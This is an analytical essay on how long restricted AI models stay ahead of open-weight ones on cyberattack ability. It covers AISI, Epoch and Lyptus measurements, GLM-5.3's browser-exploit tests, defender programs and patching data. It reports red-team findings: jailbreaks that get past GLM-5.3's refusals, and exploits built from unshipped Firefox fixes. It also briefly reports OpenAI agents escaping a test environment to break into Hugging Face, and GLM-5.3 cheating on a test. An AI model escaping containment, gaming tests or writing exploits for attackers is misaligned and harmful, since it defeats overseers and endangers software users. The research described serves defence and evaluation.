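Hardening time is how long an organization needs to secure its systems against the capability. Advance warning is the time between a credible forecast and the first restricted model that has the capability. The head start is the time between that restricted model and an open-weight equivalent. Suppose a restricted model appears in January and an open-weight equivalent in June, and a hospital needs eight months to replace its old remote-access software. If the hospital begins in January, it finishes in September, three months late. If a forecast persuades it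 to begin the previous September, it finishes in May.

Some preparation, such as searching a company's own code for flaws, needs the restricted model and can't begin until the developer grants access. Much of it can begin without the model, including Toner's suggestions of training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a major attack. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged a similar approach, which they defined as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion.

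### Finding the date when restricted models were equally good

Researchers measure a head start by comparing an open-weight model with the first restricted model that did as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), defines it as the time from the earliest date on which any restricted model had an equal or higher score to the open-weight model's release. On a general index of AI ability, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

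The best restricted model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. No open-weight model had matched it by June, so nobody could say then how long its head start would be. A lag measured this way can be known only after an open-weight model catches up, so applying past lags to the newest models assumes that their head starts will be about as long.

The rule also measures the lag at its shortest, on the day a new open-weight model comes out. If no better open-weight model appears for three months, a four-month lag grows to seven months without any model getting better or worse. The lag also depends on which dates are used. Z.ai held back its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of extra safety testing, during which attackers could not download it.

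In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and restricted models on computer security. Its testers gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. A technically minded novice could do 18 of the tasks, while 8 would normally require someone with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best restricted models of February 2026, which were four months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives the interval as 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched a restricted model five months older.

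The gap was wider on AISI's simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyberattacks. AISI's summary figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

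AISI puts less weight on the network result because it covers only a few ranges. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A larger uncertainty is how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 produced some of the biggest jumps AISI has recorded. AISI warned that its result could not predict this.

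Other groups have also estimated the lag. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has a computer security index. GLM-5.3 has the highest score of any open-weight model on the index, and restricted models had reached that score six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (November 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

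Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and timed ten professional security experts to work out each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Open-weight models trailed the best restricted models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The summary site *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* attributes that figure to GLM-5. Lyptus found that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best restricted model.

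| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, time horizon | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

### Why the estimates differ, and whether the gap is shrinking

The table covers three different open-weight models, which explains only part of the spread. CAISI and Epoch tested the same model, yet their results differ by two or three months, and AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 differ by nearly as much. The kind of task also seems to matter a good deal. Open-weight models come closer on short, self-contained problems than on long intrusions.

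The number of tokens a model may use on each task can matter even more. When Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with a limit of ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling rate, which is longer than any lag in the table. Some of the gain may come from the second try. But an attacker who gives a cheap open-weight model five times as many tokens might close much of the gap with the leading models, so a lag measured at equal token limits could overstate defenders' protection.

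There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers know the public benchmarks and can tune their models to them. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests across AI generally and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This evidence is suggestive at best, as the essay acknowledges. Testers with private questions often run open-weight models through outside providers, and a provider that runs a model badly makes the gap look bigger.

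AISI is the only one of these groups with estimates for two periods, and its estimated lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The ranges overlap, and each depends on a handful of models. Epoch AI's later estimate of 6–7 months doesn't continue the decline, but it uses a different measure, so it doesn't refute the decline either. For AI in general, Epoch found an average lag of 4 months since January 2026, while an earlier estimate in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was 4–8 months. Together, these estimates show that the best open-weight models were usually less than 8 months behind in 2026, but they are too limited to predict a gap of 2 months next year.

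A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of security task leading models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, restricted models that are four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag will give those with access to the restricted models a bigger advantage.

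### How GLM-5.3 compares with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview restricted because it could build working exploits largely by itself. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic tested whether it could do the same. On ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). With so few successes, the difference could easily be luck.

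On Anthropic's own, harder benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all of them. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser, and the model combined several into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of the tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) identify the lack of safeguards as the main danger. They got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They conclude that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" for malicious users, though they acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

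Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. It also chose which tests to publish. But a company gains little commercially from announcing that a rival's free model almost equals one of its own. Other testers also agree with at least part of the finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for security work that it had seen. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploit code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

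GLM-5.3 did less well in tests of longer attacks. It completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in restricted models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests that open-weight models lag restricted ones by up to eight months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

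Irregular also found that, in a test of finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs examined. Restricted models also draw on memorized code. But Chrome's JavaScript engine is open source too, and a model trained later may have seen more discussion of its old flaws. Some of GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench could therefore come from memorization, which would tell us little about how it would do on unfamiliar programs.

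So the head start was about four months for writing browser exploits and probably longer for carrying out a whole intrusion. A head start can also end abruptly. Shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared, another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had overtaken GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks and failed at the hardest levels of ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A one-year security plan based on that result would have been wrong within weeks.

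### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, before attackers could get anything similar. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Like Mozilla's 271, this figure counts discoveries, which don't protect users until they have the fixes. A published fix can even help attackers before it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox from fixes that users had not yet received.

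Public disclosures are a somewhat better sign of progress, because companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product once they have a fix. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, summarizes a study that compared 13 large American companies in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 companies, which include Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, had been disclosing about 29 flaws each per month. With Mythos Preview they disclosed roughly 36 more, an increase of about 120 percent. The number found by their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

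The gain shrinks to about 40 percent when the Glasswing companies are compared with 26 large firms outside China. This is probably the fairer comparison, since those firms resemble the Glasswing companies more closely and many presumably had other AI tools. Anthropic also chose the participants and may have picked companies that were about to do more security work anyway. However, the program may also have helped firms that were not in it, because freelance researchers who had been looking for flaws in the 13 companies' products moved on to other companies' software.

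The two estimates give a rough idea of what the head start achieved. If each of the 13 companies disclosed 36 extra flaws a month, together they would have disclosed about 1,900 more in the four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. If the true gain is 40 percent on the same starting figure, the total is about 600. Either total would be a real improvement for users of those products, but the estimates don't show what share of the exploitable flaws remained, which is what would matter to an attacker with GLM-5.3.

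OpenAI runs a comparable program called Daybreak. In November 2026 it gave some Daybreak customers a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, and said security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using it. The company also credited the model with research on flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

The value of such access depends on what defenders could download instead. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had an earlier Daybreak model and an open-weight DeepSeek model attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax reports that the Daybreak model achieved about 81 percent of the objectives and the DeepSeek model 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's. There, the Daybreak model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. A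 defender who wants to test an ordinary network would lose fairly little by using the free DeepSeek model.

Open-weight models also find flaws for defenders. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, says the model discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Like the Glasswing total, this figure counts discoveries.

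### Whether four to seven months is enough

Estimates of hardening time are much rougher than estimates of the head start. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that hardening the old software in power and water systems can take years. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. In June 2026, Anthropic's deputy security chief reportedly suggested that defenders faced 18 difficult months. This forecast is a judgment about a whole period, not a measured repair time, but it can serve for a rough calculation.

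If hardening takes 18 months and the head start is four to seven months, defenders who begin when the restricted model appears will be exposed for 11 to 14 months after attackers can download an equivalent. To avoid that, they would have to be warned and start hardening 11 to 14 months before the restricted model appears. The warnings of 2026 came much later, about two months after Mythos Preview appeared and about two months before GLM-5.3. Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026) reports that on June 4 an AISI official, Andrew Strait, said open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have abilities similar to those of Mythos. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that later that month, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that a dramatic increase in cyber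 threats was months away.

Organizations differ widely in how long they need to harden their systems, so a single figure of 18 months is of limited use. A browser maker that can update most of its users within weeks is ready whether the head start is four months or seven, while a water utility that needs three years isn't ready in either case. The exact lag matters mostly for organizations in between, such as a company that could replace its exposed systems in six months if it started at once. For the rest, better data on hardening time would be more useful than another measurement of the lag.

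After the head start ends, defenders with access to restricted models still have better tools than most attackers. Toner thinks this helps to some extent in some cases. A better model can find the next flaw in a program before an attacker with an older model does, but it helps much less when a hospital's scanner runs on an operating system that nobody updates anymore. Some preparation also lasts. For example, once the hospital has disconnected that scanner from the internet, it doesn't have to repeat the work for every new model.

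The comparison also assumes that defenders have access, and most don't. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face defended itself with open-weight models because it couldn't use sufficiently capable restricted ones. Software executive Philip Rathle describes the case in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Organizations outside Glasswing and Daybreak benefit from the fixes that admitted companies ship, but they can't use the new capability to search their own code or fight off an intruder until an open-weight model arrives, which is when attackers get it too. Diffusion advocates can fairly say that a longer head start makes these organizations wait longer. Halt advocates can reply that the admitted companies write most of the software that everyone else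 depends on, and that four months was too little even for them.

Closed models already have another head start over open-weight ones. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protections than its earlier ranges and no planted route for an attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will be able to take control of Zero Energy between January and April 2027. AISI can check this by testing each new open-weight model on the network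 when it is released.

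## Whether flaws are fixed before they are exploited

The weaknesses that AISI plants in its simulated networks stay there for every model to find. In real software, the maker can fix a flaw and users can install the fix, and the dates of a few events show whether they did so in time. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it. The maker writes a fix, which for open-source software usually appears in the public code before users can install it. The maker then releases an update, which users install sooner or later. The first attack can come at any point in this sequence, including before the maker knows about the flaw.

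Suppose a researcher reports a browser flaw on March 3. The fix appears in the public code on March 10, the update comes out on March 17, the first known attack happens on March 25, and a hospital installs the update on April 20. The time to exploit is 8 days and the hospital's time to patch is 34 days, both counted from the update's release. The hospital therefore remained exposed for 26 days after the first known attack. The patch gap, which runs from when the fix is visible in public code to when users get it, is 7 days for anyone whose browser updates itself on release day.

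If the first attack had come on March 12, the time to exploit would have been −5 days. People usually take a negative value to mean that attackers found the flaw on their own, but here they could have learned of it by reading the fix. A single average doesn't distinguish these two kinds of attack, although the maker can prevent the first only by finding more flaws itself and can prevent the second by releasing the fix sooner.

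### A falling average with two explanations

*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) reports that, by Google's count, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and five days in 2023. Google's Mandiant division, which investigates break-ins for clients, has since estimated a mean of −7 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) interprets the negative figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, and calls the change an acceleration.

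Healey and Jain, of Columbia University, had read the fall to five days as good news. They suggested that perhaps companies were patching promptly, so attackers had to hurry or give up, since an attacker who waited two months would find few machines still open. They cited data from Cobalt, a company that tests clients' systems by trying to break into them. Its clients' median time to resolve serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days.

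Faster patching and faster attackers can produce the same average time from a fix to the first attack. Suppose attackers first use four flaws 2, 8, 60 and 180 days after the fixes come out, for a mean of 62.5 days. If companies then start patching everything within a month, the two late attacks are no longer worth carrying out, and the mean drops to 5 days even though attackers are no faster. Now suppose instead that patching stays slow and attackers speed up, using the same four flaws after 0, 2, 6 and 12 days. The mean is again 5 days, but defenders have less time to patch each flaw than before.

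The average includes only flaws that somebody attacked, so it leaves out the defenders' successes, the flaws that everyone patched before any attack. Counting the exploited flaws would help, since there are two in the first case and four in the second. Healey and Jain say the number of exploited flaws has held fairly steady since 2017, though we would expect it to fall if patching simply made attacks disappear. But zero-days rose from about 62 percent of exploited flaws in 2020 to 70 percent in 2023. Attackers may have replaced old flaws that no longer worked with new ones, as Healey and Jain would expect if defenders were doing well.

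A shift toward zero-days also lowers the average by itself. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the fix and other flaws 60 days after it. If zero-days make up 62 percent of the total, the mean is about 4 days. At 70 percent it is −3 days, even though neither interval has changed. Some of the fall below zero may therefore come from the mix of flaws, and faster patching would not change that part.

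Other data could separate the two readings:

| What to measure | If faster patching forces attackers to hurry | If attackers are pulling ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time organizations take to patch | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Age of the flaws attackers use | Falls | Stays high, because old flaws still work |
| Victims per exploited flaw | Fall | Rise |
| Price of a new zero-day | Rises | Falls |

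The first and last rows have some data. Cobalt's patching times fit the hopeful reading, and so do the rising zero-day prices that Healey and Jain cite from Crowdfense, a company that trades in exploits. Both series mostly predate AI models that can write exploits, so they mostly reflect the work of human attackers and defenders. The same is largely true of Mandiant's figure of −7 days. Kutscher says that 2025 was not the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from ordinary human and organizational failures.

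Undetected attacks weaken the series further, because the first recorded attack is only the earliest one investigators have found. Intruders have kept BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network equipment, in place for nearly 400 days, according to Kutscher, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so evidence of how the intruders got in is often gone by the time anyone looks. Better detective work can therefore uncover earlier attacks and lower the average without any change in what attackers do. Because the average is a mean, one case can shift it considerably. In a sample of 50 flaws, learning that spies had used one of them 400 days earlier than previously thought would lower the average by eight days.

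### How quickly organizations install fixes

The patching data for 2025 fit the pessimistic reading better. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* tracks how organizations handle flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of flaws that attackers have already used. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43.

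Organizations also had more listed flaws to patch. The median was 11 in the earlier year, and Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the increase at roughly 50 percent. Fixing 38 percent of 11 flaws means about 4 repairs, and fixing 26 percent of 16 or 17 also means about 4. Multiplying a median by an overall percentage is crude, but it suggests that organizations fixed about as many flaws as before. The center likewise describes repair productivity as stagnant. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind, but any added effort doesn't show in this rough count of completed repairs.

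The median of 43 days probably makes patching look quicker than it is. If organizations completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws, half of the flaws can't have been completely fixed within 43 days, so the median must describe single repairs or some narrower group.

Even so, it can give an idea of how patching speed and attack speed interact. Suppose machines receive a fix at a constant rate, so that the share still open after t days is:

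share open = 0.5^(t/m)

If the median time to patch is 43 days, 36 percent of machines are still open to an attacker who arrives after 63 days, and 92 percent to one who arrives after 5 days. Getting the median back down to 32 days would reduce those shares to 26 and 90 percent. Patching 11 days sooner makes little difference now that attackers take less than a week, though it was useful when they took two months. A median of 3 days would leave 31 percent of machines open on day 5.

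The quality of the patching data is mixed. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, contributed more than a billion repair records over four editions of the report, but it sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and benefits if patching looks like a crisis. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) comes from another supplier of Verizon's data and recommends "exposure management", the kind of product Tenable sells. But organizations that pay for such tools probably patch faster than those that don't, so patching overall may be even slower than these companies report.

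Changes in what gets counted can also distort these measures. CISA decides which flaws enter its catalog, so patching times could lengthen because CISA added flaws that are harder to fix. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla used to group certain flaws that it found itself under one CVE number and now publishes each separately, which will raise the count without any change in the software. Different samples can also disagree about basic facts. Exploiting a flaw became the most common way to break in only in the latest edition of Verizon's data, while in Mandiant's it had held that position for six years.

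### CISA's three-day deadline

On June 10, 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws much faster. Its directive sorts flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. They have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the new timetable, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, requires cloud providers to follow matching rules by the same date.

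Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA justified the directive partly by the number of flaws AI finds and the shrinking time for repairing them. The directive also lets agencies put off repairing lower-risk flaws. That is sensible if their capacity for repair is as stagnant as it appears in the Verizon figures, because a team that can't fix every flaw should fix the riskiest ones first.

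The deadline can't protect the first victims because it applies to a flaw only after attackers have exploited it. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* adds that CISA's guidance doesn't address attacks before a flaw enters the catalog, or flaws that have no patch. The directive does require agencies to look for signs of earlier intrusions, which is the right precaution when the average attack comes before the fix. It binds only federal agencies, though CISA urges everyone else to follow it.

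### Attacks built from fixes that users did not have yet

Installing every update the day it came out would not have protected Firefox users in the autumn of 2026. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could break into the newest version of the browser by studying fixes that Mozilla had added to its public code but not yet shipped.

The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each release, the model worked offline with that version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day the version came out (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). The researchers told it to look for fixes missing from the current release, then gave it no further help. It had 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking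 on anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Its fastest success took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. Mozilla describes security fixes in its code as ordinary improvements and keeps the detailed bug reports private until most users have updated, but the model still picked out the relevant changes. No provider's safeguards interrupted it, including Z.ai's. Mozilla has also seen signs that the model can do this, according to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*.

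GLM-5.3 could not attack the most recent versions of Firefox using a published fix alone. It also needed an unpublished flaw to get past the sandbox, a compartment in which Firefox runs each website to contain attacks. The model rediscovered that flaw in every attempt. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Epoch expects attacks on that version to be considerably harder, though it has not shown that they would fail.

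The second flaw is the part of the experiment most relevant to the wider dispute. It had survived months of searching by Mozilla with some of the best restricted models. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla looked specifically for ways out of the sandbox by having the model assume that an attacker already controlled the inside. After that work, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A halt advocate can point out that a free model then broke into six releases in a row.

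If a free model finds a flaw every time, Mozilla could have found it with the same model, probably for about the price of one attack. Fixing the flaw also removed a step that all the attacks on recent versions shared. Mozilla argued that attackers lose their advantage once machines can find every flaw a skilled person can, because finding flaws becomes cheap for defenders too. The experiment is compatible with that argument if Mozilla is still partway through finding and fixing the existing flaws. If the next two open-weight models each found another such flaw, that would count against the argument.

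#### Why Chrome held out

Epoch spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google Chrome, and none worked. Total spending on Firefox also exceeded $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, but attacks worked on six releases. That averages about $17,000 per release. The figure of $1,000 for each Firefox version leaves out the preparation, so it isn't comparable to the Chrome total, but it is about what an attacker who already had the setup would pay for a seventh release.

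Defensive investment may explain the difference. Mozilla admits that it can't afford to stop everything to rewrite decades of old code in a safer programming language, and Google has far more money to spend on its browser. But Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that it had won an award for fast patching two years running. If one of the industry's quicker teams left an opening this cheap to exploit, slower ones probably have too.

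Ament and colleagues caution that the failure on Chrome isn't strong evidence that attacks would fail with better instructions or a more capable open-weight model. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose the Chrome budget had paid for 100 independent attempts at $1,000 each. If each attempt had a 3 percent chance of success, all 100 would still fail about one time in twenty. At that success rate, a working attack would cost about $33,000 on average, which a ransomware gang could easily afford.

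Such models can sometimes exploit Chrome, too. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known Chrome flaws into an exploit. This took eight hours of computing, $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention. The task was easier because the model received public information about the flaws, but the result shows how little protection users have when they put off an update.

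#### How software makers could shorten the gap

Firefox was releasing updates about once a week during the experiment, on a faster schedule that Mozilla adopted in September. Starting from what was public on release day, GLM-5.3 had a working attack within two days, roughly five days or more before the next weekly update. Chrome also updates weekly. A browser maker relying on speed alone to prevent such attacks would have to ship fixes within hours of publishing them, and every user would have to install them immediately.

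Secrecy could help more. Epoch recommends that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and that they avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws an attacker could combine. Mozilla replied on October 29 with a similar plan (Thomas, *Firefox*). It wants to space out fixes for different layers of the browser's defenses, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues about the next. It already withholds some of the tests that check whether a repair works, since these can reveal how to trigger the flaw. Spacing out fixes alone would not have stopped the attacks on the latest versions, because the second flaw they used wasn't public.

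A flaw also stops being secret when its fix ships, because anyone can then compare the new version with the old one. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model produced eight complete attacks (38 percent). From 18 patches for Firefox, whose source code is public, it produced eight exploits (44 percent). The two tasks differ, but the similar rates suggest that hiding source code is a weak defense against the best models. Epoch expects open-weight models to acquire the same skill, though it hasn't tested them on it.

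Most products are also updated far less often than weekly. KIberblick reports that Epoch is especially worried about routers and smartphones, whose makers often take weeks or months to deliver a fix. Small projects also have little time to act. In August 2026, according to KIberblick, somebody scanned a proposed security fix ten minutes after a volunteer working on the OCaml programming language posted it.

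Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall offense–defense balance. They measured what an attacker could do by producing working exploits in a laboratory, not by observing first attacks on the public. But their design is easier to interpret than the time-to-exploit average because it gives the hours and dollars needed to turn a published fix into an attack, and those hours can be compared with the hours until the fix reaches users. Other laboratories can repeat the test because the model and the browser's code are public. Z.ai could also have run it before publishing the weights, when the result might still have affected its decision to publish them.

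### Why the slowest organizations may matter most

The average time to install a fix doesn't show how many organizations are still exposed at a given moment. If 100 organizations all install a fix on day 20, and in another group of 100 half install it on day 2 and half on day 38, both groups average 20 days. But an attack on day 30 could reach 50 organizations in the second group and none in the first. If AI lets attackers target all 50 with little extra effort, the harm depends on the slow half, and faster patching by the other half won't reduce it.

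*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, makes a similar argument. It distinguishes large technology companies from "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and patch late. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. A written policy is an imperfect measure of behavior, since a small firm without one may have computers that update automatically. Still, two weeks is a long time compared with the two days Epoch took to produce its attacks.

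Murphy and Stone think criminals haven't already ruined these companies because there are more vulnerable organizations than skilled people to attack them. Many of those people can earn a comfortable living in legitimate software jobs, and the risk of arrest deters others. Attackers therefore choose targets that are worth the work, and a vulnerable company can go unharmed because nobody has bothered to attack it.

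Cheaper attacks would put more organizations at risk. Suppose a break-in takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, and an attacker expects to make $2,000 from a small clinic. The clinic isn't worth attacking, however badly it patches. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the clinic becomes a worthwhile target even though its defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone add that slow organizations can't catch up simply by copying today's best defenders, because AI will also let attackers produce exploits sooner. They expect many of these companies to spend more only after an attack has hurt them. Even then, a company may spend too little, since its customers bear much of the harm from a data leak.

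Diffusion advocates can partly answer this by pointing out that slow organizations don't do all their own patching. As Murphy and Stone acknowledge, some of what Apple and Google spend on security benefits everyone who uses their devices and services. Moving a clinic's records to a well-run cloud service could improve its defenses more than years of urging its staff to install updates. But many organizations also have software that they wrote themselves or adapted heavily, and no outside company will ship a fix for it. An open-weight model might help find flaws in it, but someone would still have to test the repair and risk interrupting the work that depends on the software.

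Better data could show how much the slow organizations matter. Qualys has enough repair records to plot what share of flaws remains open after any number of days. If it or Verizon published that curve separately for small firms, hospitals and utilities, with the share still open after 3, 14 and 90 days, outsiders could see whether the slowest were improving. A fall in the overall median wouldn't show this, because it could come entirely from companies that were already quick.

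## How often attacks succeed against the best defenses

Residual attack success is the share of attacks that succeed against the best defense available. Some attacks succeed even when software is patched promptly, because they use flaws that nobody has reported or passwords that employees were tricked into revealing. Both camps would welcome a fall in this share, but each interprets a count of discovered flaws as support for its own position.

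A residual rate means little without knowing which defense the attack faced, who attacked, how many attempts they made, and what counted as success. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, in 2 of 10 attempts. That is a 20 percent success rate per attempt, but a company that faced all ten would have lost its network. The defense was also minimal, since AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. A run that stopped at step 31 would have counted as a failure, although most companies would still consider it a successful attack.

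### How repeated attempts change a low rate

Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

An attacker who succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once in 300 attempts. A defense that let through only 0.1 percent of attempts would reduce this chance to 26 percent. Machine labor makes 300 attempts affordable. A range run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 300 runs would cost $25,500.

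Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 99 of 100 hospitals have fixed a certain vulnerability. An attack that needs it works on 1 percent of hospitals, but an attacker who picks one hospital at random and repeats the attack 300 times still has only a 1 percent chance of getting in. An attacker who tries each hospital once is certain to find the vulnerable one. The same 1 percent rate leaves nearly every hospital safe if attempts fail because the vulnerability is fixed, but if each attempt fails independently by chance, 300 attempts have about a 95 percent chance of breaking into any given hospital.

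Bans and detection also limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose the developer of a restricted model notices 10 percent of failed attempts and closes the account each time. The chance of succeeding before the account is gone is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

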